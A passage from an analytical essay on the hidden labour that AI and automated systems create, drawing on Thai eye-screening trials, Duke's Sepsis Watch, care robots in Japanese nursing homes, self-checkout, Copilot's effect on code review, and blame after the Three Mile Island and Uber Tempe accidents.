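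*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinics checked patients' eyes before AI. Nurses photographed the eyes and made a first assessment. They emailed the normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got the results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how serious the damage was.

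Google had a program that could read such photographs with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. It tried the program in 11 Thai clinics. Beede, a Google researcher, and her colleagues visited the clinics over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. Several nurses had looked forward to using the program's results as proof of their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one said.

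The developers had trained the program on high-quality images and designed it to reject any photograph below a certain standard. This was sensible, since a blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease. But the nurses were working quickly, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of their images.

Those rejections would not lower an accuracy score based only on the images the program accepted, but they still created work. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, sometimes without success. They found the referrals especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease themselves.

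Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the program ran on distant computers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, or two to three minutes per patient for one photograph of each eye. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

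The researchers responded by changing the rule for rejected images. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. If the program rejects images from 200 of every 1,000 patients, all 200 have to travel under the old rule. If a specialist instead spends three minutes on each patient, ten hours of review spares everyone whose journey would have been unnecessary. That is probably a good trade, but it takes up specialists' time, and the program was introduced because specialists were scarce.

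### An accurate referral that nobody follows up

The program remained accurate outside the laboratory. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020 (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). It caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while the regional specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%. Both correctly identified about 95% of the patients without such a condition. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

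Very few of the patients referred during this project went to see a doctor, according to MedPath's *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, the registration of a follow-up trial. A correct referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient sees a specialist, and that takes appointments, reminders and records that two hospitals can share. The project had not connected the program to any system for tracking patients.

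The follow-up trial, at a hospital in Ayutthaya province, combined the program with referral tracking. For eight months, Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues (2023) alternated weekly between AI screening and the usual screening by staff, with 1,454 patients. Among those referred for retinopathy, 89% attended after AI screening and 73% after the usual screening. The screening staff were also more satisfied once they had the AI.

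That is a worthwhile gain, but it cannot all be credited to the program. A specialist also reread the AI group's photographs, and staff made contact when the two readings disagreed. A nurse at the receiving hospital recorded who came. The trial compared two ways of organising a clinic, one with AI and one without, so it cannot separate the effect of a quick result from that of the people who followed it up. Other evidence also suggests that AI screening can improve attendance. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a study in which people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend their specialist appointments.

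Google has since moved from running studies to licensing the program. Wang (2025), the head of Google Thailand, announced in February 2025 that a licensee, Perceptra, would support about a million free screenings in poorly served Thai communities over ten years. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports over one million screenings so far across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes, but gives no separate figure for Thailand.

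A larger Thai study might have shown how much repair work remains. MedPath's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* describes a plan from October 2022 to compare AI with the usual screening in 34,500 patients and to measure staff satisfaction. The entry lists the study's status as unknown and has not been updated in about three years. Thailand's health ministry remains keen on the technology, and in November 2026 it signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that aims to expand retinal screening from two million people to four million with the help of AI, according to Sanook (2026), a Thai news site. The agreement is not with Google, so it is little evidence of how widely clinics use Google's program.

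### Phoning the doctor at Duke

The Thai researchers discovered much of the repair work after the program had reached the clinics. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, developers planned for some of it while they were still building their system.

Sepsis Watch estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Its developers trained the model on 42,000 hospital stays. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, and details such as age and existing illnesses to update each patient's risk every hour. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how a group of clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the steps for turning the model's output into treatment while others on the team worked on the model. The group also built an application that displayed the patients in the emergency department. Work on these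 arrangements began in 2016, and the system went live in November 2018.

The team assigned rapid response nurses, who normally help with patients whose condition is getting worse, to monitor the application. When Sepsis Watch flagged someone in the emergency department as high risk, a nurse phoned the doctor there, who decided what to do.

This call was hard to make because doctors are used to giving nurses instructions, and here a nurse from another team was raising a possible diagnosis with the doctor responsible for the patient. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a conversation between Elish and two members of the Duke team, explains that the system disrupted both power relations and the flow of information. The nurses had to repair both. They used what they knew of the emergency team's schedules, for example, because a doctor in the middle of treating someone else is unlikely to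 welcome a call about a risk score.

The nurse also had to turn the score into something a doctor could use. The doctor could not tell from the score alone why this patient needed attention before others in a busy department. The nurse could look into the case first and then describe it in clinical terms. If the nurse sounded too sure, it might seem like telling the doctor how to do the job, but just reading out the score would give the doctor little reason to act. Perfect predictions would not remove this difficulty, because the doctor could not know in advance that a particular prediction was right.

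*Pseudo-Automation* uses "relational patchwork" to mean repairing strained encounters caused by gaps in automation. Its examples come from shops, where staff increasingly supervise and correct the people who have been given part of the shop's work. The Duke nurses were in a different position, but they too used social skill to make up for something the technology could not do.

Duke's developers treated the calls as part of the system because a risk score has no effect until somebody treats the patient. The team's membership reflects this. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) lists 27 authors, including Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner, and Elish, an anthropologist. Elish therefore took part in the project she was observing, which gave her unusually good access but makes her account less independent.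 *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes her as saying that such projects will fail "when the only resources are put towards the technology itself".

During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review. If these were 21 different people and a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the work would take three and a half hours a day, or nearly 1,300 hours a year. The ten minutes is an assumption, but the emergency department has about 80,000 visits a year, so even a short task that arises in one visit out of ten has to be scheduled into someone's working day.

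Whether patients benefited is less clear. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, calls Sepsis Watch a success story and credits the nurses' social and emotional labour as well as the engineering. The 2025 review reports that the system was available 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, with about 29 hours of interruptions. It also states that treatment improved, but its supporting figures (62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours, and 90% had the recommended blood cultures) describe care before the launch. The review gives no later figures to compare them with, so they cannot show an improvement.

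The same review describes Sepsis Watch as still under evaluation. It also cites a newer study by Valan and colleagues, who tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by another organisation, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether another hospital's nurses would know when to phone or whether its doctors would listen.

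### Costs that fade and costs that recur

Some repair work may be temporary. Staff learn, engineers fix faults, and procedures that seem awkward at first become routine. The Thai researchers had to change only one rule to spare many patients a needless journey, and staff in the later trial liked working with the program. Programmers may be another example. AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial but seemed to save time for the ten who returned for the second. Their tools had also improved, though, so experience may explain only part of the change.

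People have often called this work temporary. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* cites Irani (2015) on how people come to see the human labour behind apparently automatic services as a stopgap until engineers find a solution. Whether the work is temporary depends on what causes it.

| Repair work | How often somebody has to do it |
|---|---|
| Designing Duke's procedure for warnings | Once, plus revisions |
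| Changing the Thai rule on rejected images | Once |
| Learning to use the program | Once for each new member of staff |
| Retaking or reviewing a rejected image | For every rejected image |
| Phoning a doctor about a warning | For every warning that needs a call |
| Following up a referral | For every referred patient |

The work in the first three rows matters less as the number of cases grows, but the work in the other rows grows with it. Suppose a clinic takes 100 hours to set up a system, and its staff then do an average of three minutes of repair work per patient. After 1,000 patients, the set-up works out to six minutes per patient, twice as much as the repair work. After 10,000 patients, the set-up works out to 36 seconds per patient, while the repair work has taken 500 hours in total.

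The recurring part also decides whether the investment ever pays for itself in staff time. If the system saves five minutes per patient before repair work, the net saving is two minutes, and the clinic recovers its 100 hours after 3,000 patients. If the system saves only three minutes, the clinic never recovers them, however many patients it sees. (It may still want the system, because patients get their results sooner.)

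Practice can reduce the time each case takes. An experienced nurse probably gets a usable photograph on the first attempt more often, and a doctor who has come to trust the nurse on the phone needs less persuading. But some patients' eyes are hard to photograph however skilled the nurse is. Staff also take their experience with them when they leave, so in a clinic with high turnover, new employees must repeatedly learn the same skills.

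Recurring work can shrink or disappear when somebody pays once to fix its cause. After the Thai fieldwork, Google's researchers considered adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect images and training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Better lighting or a faster connection would also help. People who object that repair work is temporary are therefore sometimes predicting that someone will make these improvements. A clinic that can't afford them will go on retaking photographs.

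Office workers face similar choices. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of AI in an organisation, discusses how people convert tables into a form that a language model can process. They can convert each table by hand, or do most of the work once by writing a short program, which will need revising if the layout of the tables changes. The account argues that such workarounds complete the system, and that adoption is a continuous process rather than a single event. It argues from experience and does not measure how long the workarounds took.

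The Work AI Index has the best available figures for the hours involved, though they are rough. Office workers reported spending 4.7 hours a week learning the tools and building agents, and 6.4 hours on upkeep. Much of the time spent learning and building could fall with experience, though workers will have to learn new tools too. Most of the upkeep recurs with each task. These are workers' own estimates from a single survey, so they cannot show whether either figure is falling.

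Checking also continues after a system has become established. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's eye-screening program in routine use at 45 sites in southern India. American ophthalmologists regraded about 1% of the photographs, and the researchers compared their grades with the program's. This is far less work than having a specialist reread every image, as the Thai study did, but it grows with the number of patients screened. At the same rate, a million screenings would require ophthalmologists to regrade the photographs of about 10,000 patients.

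The evidence shows both kinds of work, and it gives more reason to expect the recurring kind to last than to fade. The evidence on their relative size is much weaker, because the accounts from Thailand and Duke give more detail about what the repair work involved than about how long it took. A hospital could find out fairly easily by timing the work in the first month and again a year later, then dividing the minutes by the number of patients screened. It would have to include the time of the specialist who reviews the rejected images and the doctor who takes the nurse's call, since the nurse's minutes could fall because one of them had taken over the work.

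## Who does the extra work and why it goes uncounted

Who does the extra work affects whether anyone notices it and whether people keep using the system. If a doctor takes over a task from a nurse, the nurse's records show a saving, even though the hospital may have gained nothing. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) tried to explain why companies had spent so much on software for groups and got so little out of it. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) One reason was that the programs often required extra work from people who did not benefit from them.

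The simplest example is an automatic meeting scheduler. A manager lists the people who should attend, and the program looks for a time when all their electronic calendars are free. But in the 1980s, the people who kept such calendars were mainly managers with secretaries. Everyone else would have had to start keeping one so that a manager could book their time more easily. If they didn't, the program treated them as free all day and scheduled meetings they could not attend.

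Grudin asks whether a program is worthwhile if every member of a group spends an hour a week maintaining it and it saves one person an hour. In a group of ten, the hour saved would have to be worth more than ten ordinary hours. Such a program can still appeal to the people who decide whether to build it because they are managers, like the person it benefits. They can easily imagine that benefit, and they tend to overlook the work for everybody else. Testing may not correct this, because an hour in a laboratory can show how well one person uses a spreadsheet, but a group's habits take days or weeks to develop.

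Some group software avoids this problem. Email spreads the work and the benefits fairly evenly because everyone both sends and receives it. A system that divides work unfairly can also stay in use if people have no choice about using it. A hospital can require nurses to acknowledge every alert for years, even if they gain little from it.

Invisible work is work that others depend on but do not recognise as work. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued that no work is invisible in itself, because visibility depends on who is looking and what they choose to record. A family may notice a clean house but not the servant who cleaned it. Everyone on a hospital ward can see the nurses but may take much of their work for granted. Much invisible work is far older than computers, so the term is broader than hidden burden, which covers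 only the work that a system creates.

### The same robot on different wards

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed how staff at a hospital worked with TUG, a delivery robot. TUG was a box on wheels that carried supplies such as drugs and linen. It could find its way along corridors, use the lifts and announce its arrival.

Staff on the post-natal wards loved the robot. One called it "a delight" and another "my buddy", according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study. Staff on the cancer ward found the robot extremely annoying.

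Mutlu and Forlizzi traced the difference to the patients. On the post-natal wards, emergencies were less common and staff had fewer things to do at once. Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* that these wards also had a maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients and was always available to load the linen. On the medical wards, which included the cancer ward, patients needed more urgent care and staff could tolerate fewer interruptions. The robot could not tell whether it had arrived at a bad moment. It also broke down more in these wards' busy, cluttered corridors, and staff felt that it took more effort than it saved.

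That last complaint is an example of Grudin's principle within a single hospital. A record of completed deliveries would have missed it, since a one-minute interruption takes the same time on a quiet ward as on a busy one. But on the busy ward, the nurse may have to leave a sick patient to deal with it. The study recorded how people at one hospital worked and felt, not how many minutes they gained or lost. It is good evidence that the burden of a robot depends on where people use it, but it can't show whether the hospital as a whole saved time.

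### Three robots in a Japanese nursing home

Japan's government had spent more than $300 million developing care robots by 2018, hoping they would relieve a shortage of care workers. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a nursing home that was trying out three of them. The home, which he calls Sakura, had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. More than half the residents used wheelchairs, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's book about his research.

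| Robot | Purpose | Work for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hug, a lifting machine | Moving residents between bed and wheelchair | Bringing it to each resident, positioning it and putting it away |
| Paro, a furry robotic seal | Comforting and stimulating residents | Watching residents who were using it and deciding how long they should have it |
| Pepper, a humanoid | Leading exercises and other recreation | Operating it and taking part alongside residents |

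The care workers rejected Hug more firmly than the other two robots, even though it looked like the most useful because more than 80% of the workers had back pain. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they wanted to care for people with their own hands, and that one worker objected to moving residents "like a piece of luggage". Lifting someone was also a chance to talk and joke with them.

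Hug was also awkward to use. Hundt (2024) points out in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that staff had to move the machine before they could move the person, and that it was too big for some rooms and corridors. Allison puts the number of lifts at 400 a day. If Hug added two minutes to each, using it every time would take more than 13 extra hours of staff time a day, unless it also let one person do a lift that would otherwise need two.

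Paro, a robot seal, created a different kind of work for staff. A resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became so attached to it that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some staff thought this was good for her, while others worried that she was withdrawing from people. Hundt, a roboticist, criticises Wright's book for paying too little attention to what residents wanted. Ito may have found the seal a welcome relief from a noisy, tiring place. If so, the extra work may have been worth doing, although the staff still had to do it.

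Ross Clennett (2024), who writes about recruitment, quotes Wright's list of the work the robots created. Staff had to move, maintain, clean, start up, operate and store them, watch them in use, and repeatedly explain them to residents. Wright concluded that "the machines failed to save labor", and that time with the robots replaced some of the time staff had spent with residents.

The home's director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work and had them removed. The home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job the care workers were glad to give up. Managers and staff at several other homes told Wright that people had largely stopped using their care robots within a few months.

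Six weeks is a short trial, and some of the work would have become quicker with practice, but studies elsewhere also describe extra work. In the 2026 study *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, several staff said that a resident using Paro needed constant supervision. Some residents in wheelchairs were too weak to hold the seal, so staff had to steady it. *Technology in care systems* calls care workers in this position "machine babysitters".

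Other evidence is more favourable. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, most people with experience of pet robots described no additional work, although a few had needed to wean residents off a robot. The Taipei Times (2018) visited a Tokyo care home that used 20 kinds of robot. The robots had not cut its staff costs or working hours, but they had improved morale.

The largest study also found benefits from robots. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes research by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, who used a 2017 survey of about 860 nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used differences in the timing of government subsidies, and in their generosity across prefectures, to estimate what happened when a home got robots because they had become cheaper. Homes with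 robots had less trouble keeping staff. They also employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and all of the growth was in staff on flexible, often part-time, contracts.

An increase in staff is not a saving in labour. The robots may have made the job less exhausting, which let homes fill empty posts, or they may have created more work, which the new part-timers did. Better retention favours the first explanation, but the survey did not record how staff spent their time. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots.

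The type of robot helps explain why this study's findings differ from Wright's. The researchers counted bed sensors and other monitoring devices as robots, and the link between robots and higher staffing was strongest for these devices, according to the health magazine Experience Life. The magazine also reports that almost three quarters of Japanese nursing homes used some kind of robot in 2022, mostly for monitoring. A 2019 survey of more than 9,000 institutions put the share with care robots at about 10%, though the two figures may not cover the same devices. Staff don't have to fetch a bed sensor or explain it to residents every day, but they still have to answer its alerts.

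### Customers at the checkout

In shops, unpaid customers do some of the extra work. Mateescu and Elish (2019), in *AI in Context*, studied self-checkout in American grocery shops, where customers took over the scanning and packing. The remaining employees had to help when a machine would not accept an item, watch for theft and calm annoyed customers, often at several machines at once. *Pseudo-Automation*, the 2024 study of shop work, found staff doing much the same.

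Suppose a cashier can scan a basket in two minutes and a customer at self-checkout takes four. With 500 baskets a day, self-checkout saves the shop nearly 17 hours of cashiers' time and adds the same amount to the time customers spend at the till. The shop's accounts show only the saving. Customers lose no time, however, if the queue is two minutes shorter, and many people choose self-checkout for that reason. The shop also has to subtract the attendants' time from its 17 hours.

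In 2025 Long Beach, California, began requiring food and drug stores to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines. A shop with six machines now needs two attendants, which makes their work easy to count.

### Experienced programmers

Sometimes senior people take on the extra work. In open-source software, anyone can propose a change, but a small group of experienced contributors reviews most of them. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to this group after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI program that suggests code as people type.

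GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not yet others such as Java and C++. Xu and colleagues compared projects in the two groups of languages for a year before the release and a year after. If both groups would have changed in the same way without Copilot, any difference between their changes is an effect of Copilot. The researchers chose projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, because their contributors were more likely to have access to the preview.

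Among 2,755 projects, those in the supported languages gained 17.7% more new lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the others. People also had to revise the average pull request 2.4% more before it was accepted.

The researchers then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits (saved sets of changes) they had made before the release, and called the most active quarter core contributors.

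| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Core contributors | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant: the fall in core contributors' commits, the rise in commits in each of the two least active quarters, and the rise in the least active quarter's pull requests. Taken together, the changes suggest that newcomers write more code and experts review it instead of writing their own, but the 6.5% rise in core contributors' reviews is not statistically significant, with a range from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. There is better evidence that core contributors reviewed code in about 5% more projects.

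The extra reviewing is too small to explain why core contributors made fewer commits. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to take as long as about 16 commits. Core contributors did not submit fewer pull requests, so they may have written about as much code as before but in fewer, larger commits.

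Some of the pattern may not be due to Copilot. People who were unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, and unusually inactive people tend to become more active. A fair test would compare core contributors in the supported languages with equally active people in the other languages. Judging from the published equations and estimates, the researchers seem to have compared each quarter with all the contributors in the other languages, which would not remove this effect. The effect would produce the pattern in the commits column, where the least active people had the largest rise and the most active had the largest fall. It would not explain why core contributors reviewed more, though that result is one of the less certain ones.

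The study also could not observe who used Copilot, and the 2021 preview was far weaker than current tools. By itself, the study is modest evidence that work moved to senior people. There is stronger evidence that reviewing can pile up. At the software company that asked its developers to double their output, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests.

### Where the work goes

These cases, together with those from hospitals and city streets, show five main routes by which work moves. (It can also move sideways, as when a colleague has to deal with workslop.)

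| Who gets the work | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People lower in the hierarchy | Care workers looking after robots; Duke's nurses phoning doctors | Good: studies of several workplaces agree, but few measured the time |
| Senior reviewers | Experienced programmers | Fair: detailed records from one company, and weaker estimates from Microsoft's projects |
| Contractors and distant staff | Robotaxi companies' remote assistants, some of them overseas | Limited: mostly the companies' own accounts |
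| Public services | Firefighters and police officers moving robotaxis | Well documented, but mainly for one company in two cities |
| Customers | Shoppers at self-checkout | Good on what they do, poor on whether they lose time overall |

The strength of the evidence is a poor guide to the size of the burden. Researchers know a great deal about care workers because they can spend months in a nursing home if its director agrees. Remote assistants' work should be the easiest to measure, since they work paid shifts and their employers record every request, but the companies keep the figures secret.

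The routes also differ in how easily people can refuse. Sakura's staff could object to Hug, and their director listened. Shoppers can go to another shop, unless every shop has self-checkout. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the firefighters have to deal with it.

### Why nobody counts it

Organisations usually measure a tool's benefits among its users, where they expect to find them. The extra work it creates may be spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a tool saves ten minutes a day for each of 200 people in one department and adds three minutes of work a day for each of 600 people elsewhere. The department saves about 33 hours a day, and the others lose 30. A manager could easily document the saving by surveying the 200 users. Hardly anyone among the 600 would report losing three minutes, even though their combined losses cancel nine tenths of the gain.

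The extra work may also fall on a different budget from the savings. If a delivery robot replaces a porter, the transport department saves a wage, but the ward pays the nurses who unload the robot. A robotaxi company pays its own assistants, but the public pays the firefighters who deal with its cars. Neither payer has much reason to add up the total. No budget covers a shopper's extra minutes, a volunteer's evenings or a care worker's unpaid break.

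Research has a similar gap. Hundt cites a finding that 30% of papers in a range of leading robotics publications used the ageing of society to justify the work. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a review of 69 studies, found that few had looked at how robots affect care staff, even though researchers repeatedly gave the shortage of carers as a reason for their work. In 27 of the studies, researchers, nursing staff or relatives helped residents use the robot. A study can therefore report that residents benefited without counting the time of the people who helped them.

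Demonstrations can also hide the work. In Asia Times (2026), University of Edinburgh researcher Giulia De Togni describes tests of care robots in Japanese laboratories. Engineers had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and they stood nearby in case something went wrong. Some of the robots were partly or entirely remote-controlled. In a nursing home, most of this work would fall to the care staff.

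When companies do mention people, they often use the phrase "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase makes a system sound safe without describing what the person does, what they can see or whether stepping in changes anything. The paper also points to a legal incentive for vagueness, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. A company can gain from saying that a person is involved, and the law may not require it to explain how. The phrase also leaves out how long each case takes the person, so a reader cannot tell whether they glance at it or assess it again in full.

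The burden can also disappear from later surveys. If the homes where robots caused the most work stop using them, the remaining users will be those who had the least trouble. This may partly explain why most of the experienced users in the pet robot study did not mention extra work.

Workers sometimes have good reasons to keep their work out of the records. Recording it is extra work, and Star and Strauss warned that making work visible can also expose it to surveillance. If Duke timed every call its nurses made to doctors, it might hire another nurse, or it might set a target of three minutes per call.

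### Whether the gains are larger

All this extra work could still be small compared with what the systems save. To find out, researchers need data on whole organisations, with one employee's savings and another's extra work counted in the same total.

The software company with the doubled output provides the strongest evidence of a net gain, because its figures covered reviewers as well as the people writing code. Some of the growth may have had other causes, and pull requests don't measure value, but only a great deal of uncounted work would cancel a threefold rise in the total. The company's conditions were unusually favourable, so other firms would probably gain less.

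Across many employers, the gains have been harder to find. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or hours worked, and ruled out changes of more than about 1%. The workers may have used the time to do more or better work, which would not appear in these records. The tools have also improved a lot since 2024.

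The Work AI Index of 2026 found a similar gap, with far more office workers reporting gains for themselves than for their organisation. Some of the work they saved may have passed to colleagues, or the benefits may take time to show up in the organisation's results.

So the claim of a net gain is plausible for some organisations, and good data support it in at least one, but it is much weaker as a general claim about AI at work. Even complete data on an organisation leave out people who do not work there. A retailer's figures will not include its customers' time, and no AI company's accounts include the hours that curl's volunteers spend on bug reports. The Danish survey found an example in schools, where some teachers who did not use chatbots themselves had the new task of working out whether their pupils had used one to do their homework.

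## Responsibility without control

People who do the work that a system leaves undone may also take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had only limited power to control. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

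Woods's responsibility-authority double bind describes the position, before anything goes wrong, of a person who has responsibility without control. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes what happens to that person afterwards. It means more than scapegoating, because the way a system divides control largely determines who gets the blame.

### Three Mile Island

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

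The control room had no direct gauge for the water level around the reactor's core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and amid many alarms they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed it primarily on human error. A presidential commission later wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident much worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and the control room's designers had left the operators to guess at the water level. The commission also described systemic problems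 and recommended better control-room design. But a documentary 20 years later still featured a journalist saying that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

Formal rules can make this outcome more likely. In American aviation, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under these standards, and only the pilot is left to blame.

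Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, after investigators had traced them to the software. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

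### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

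| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" (an unknown object) and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
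| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. A few successive positions would have shown Herzberg moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from these limitations.

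Uber had added the one-second pause in braking so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not to make it less severe. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

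The pause began when the car was going 43 mph, about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which is enough to stop from that speed in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly.

Volvo's own emergency braking was off too. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. In the NTSB's view, Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

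Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it assigned both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or seen that the operator was not watching.

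According to the content provider's records, Vasquez's account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. On the same road during the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

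Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She had told investigators she was using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

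### The case for and against blaming Vasquez

Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony that a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

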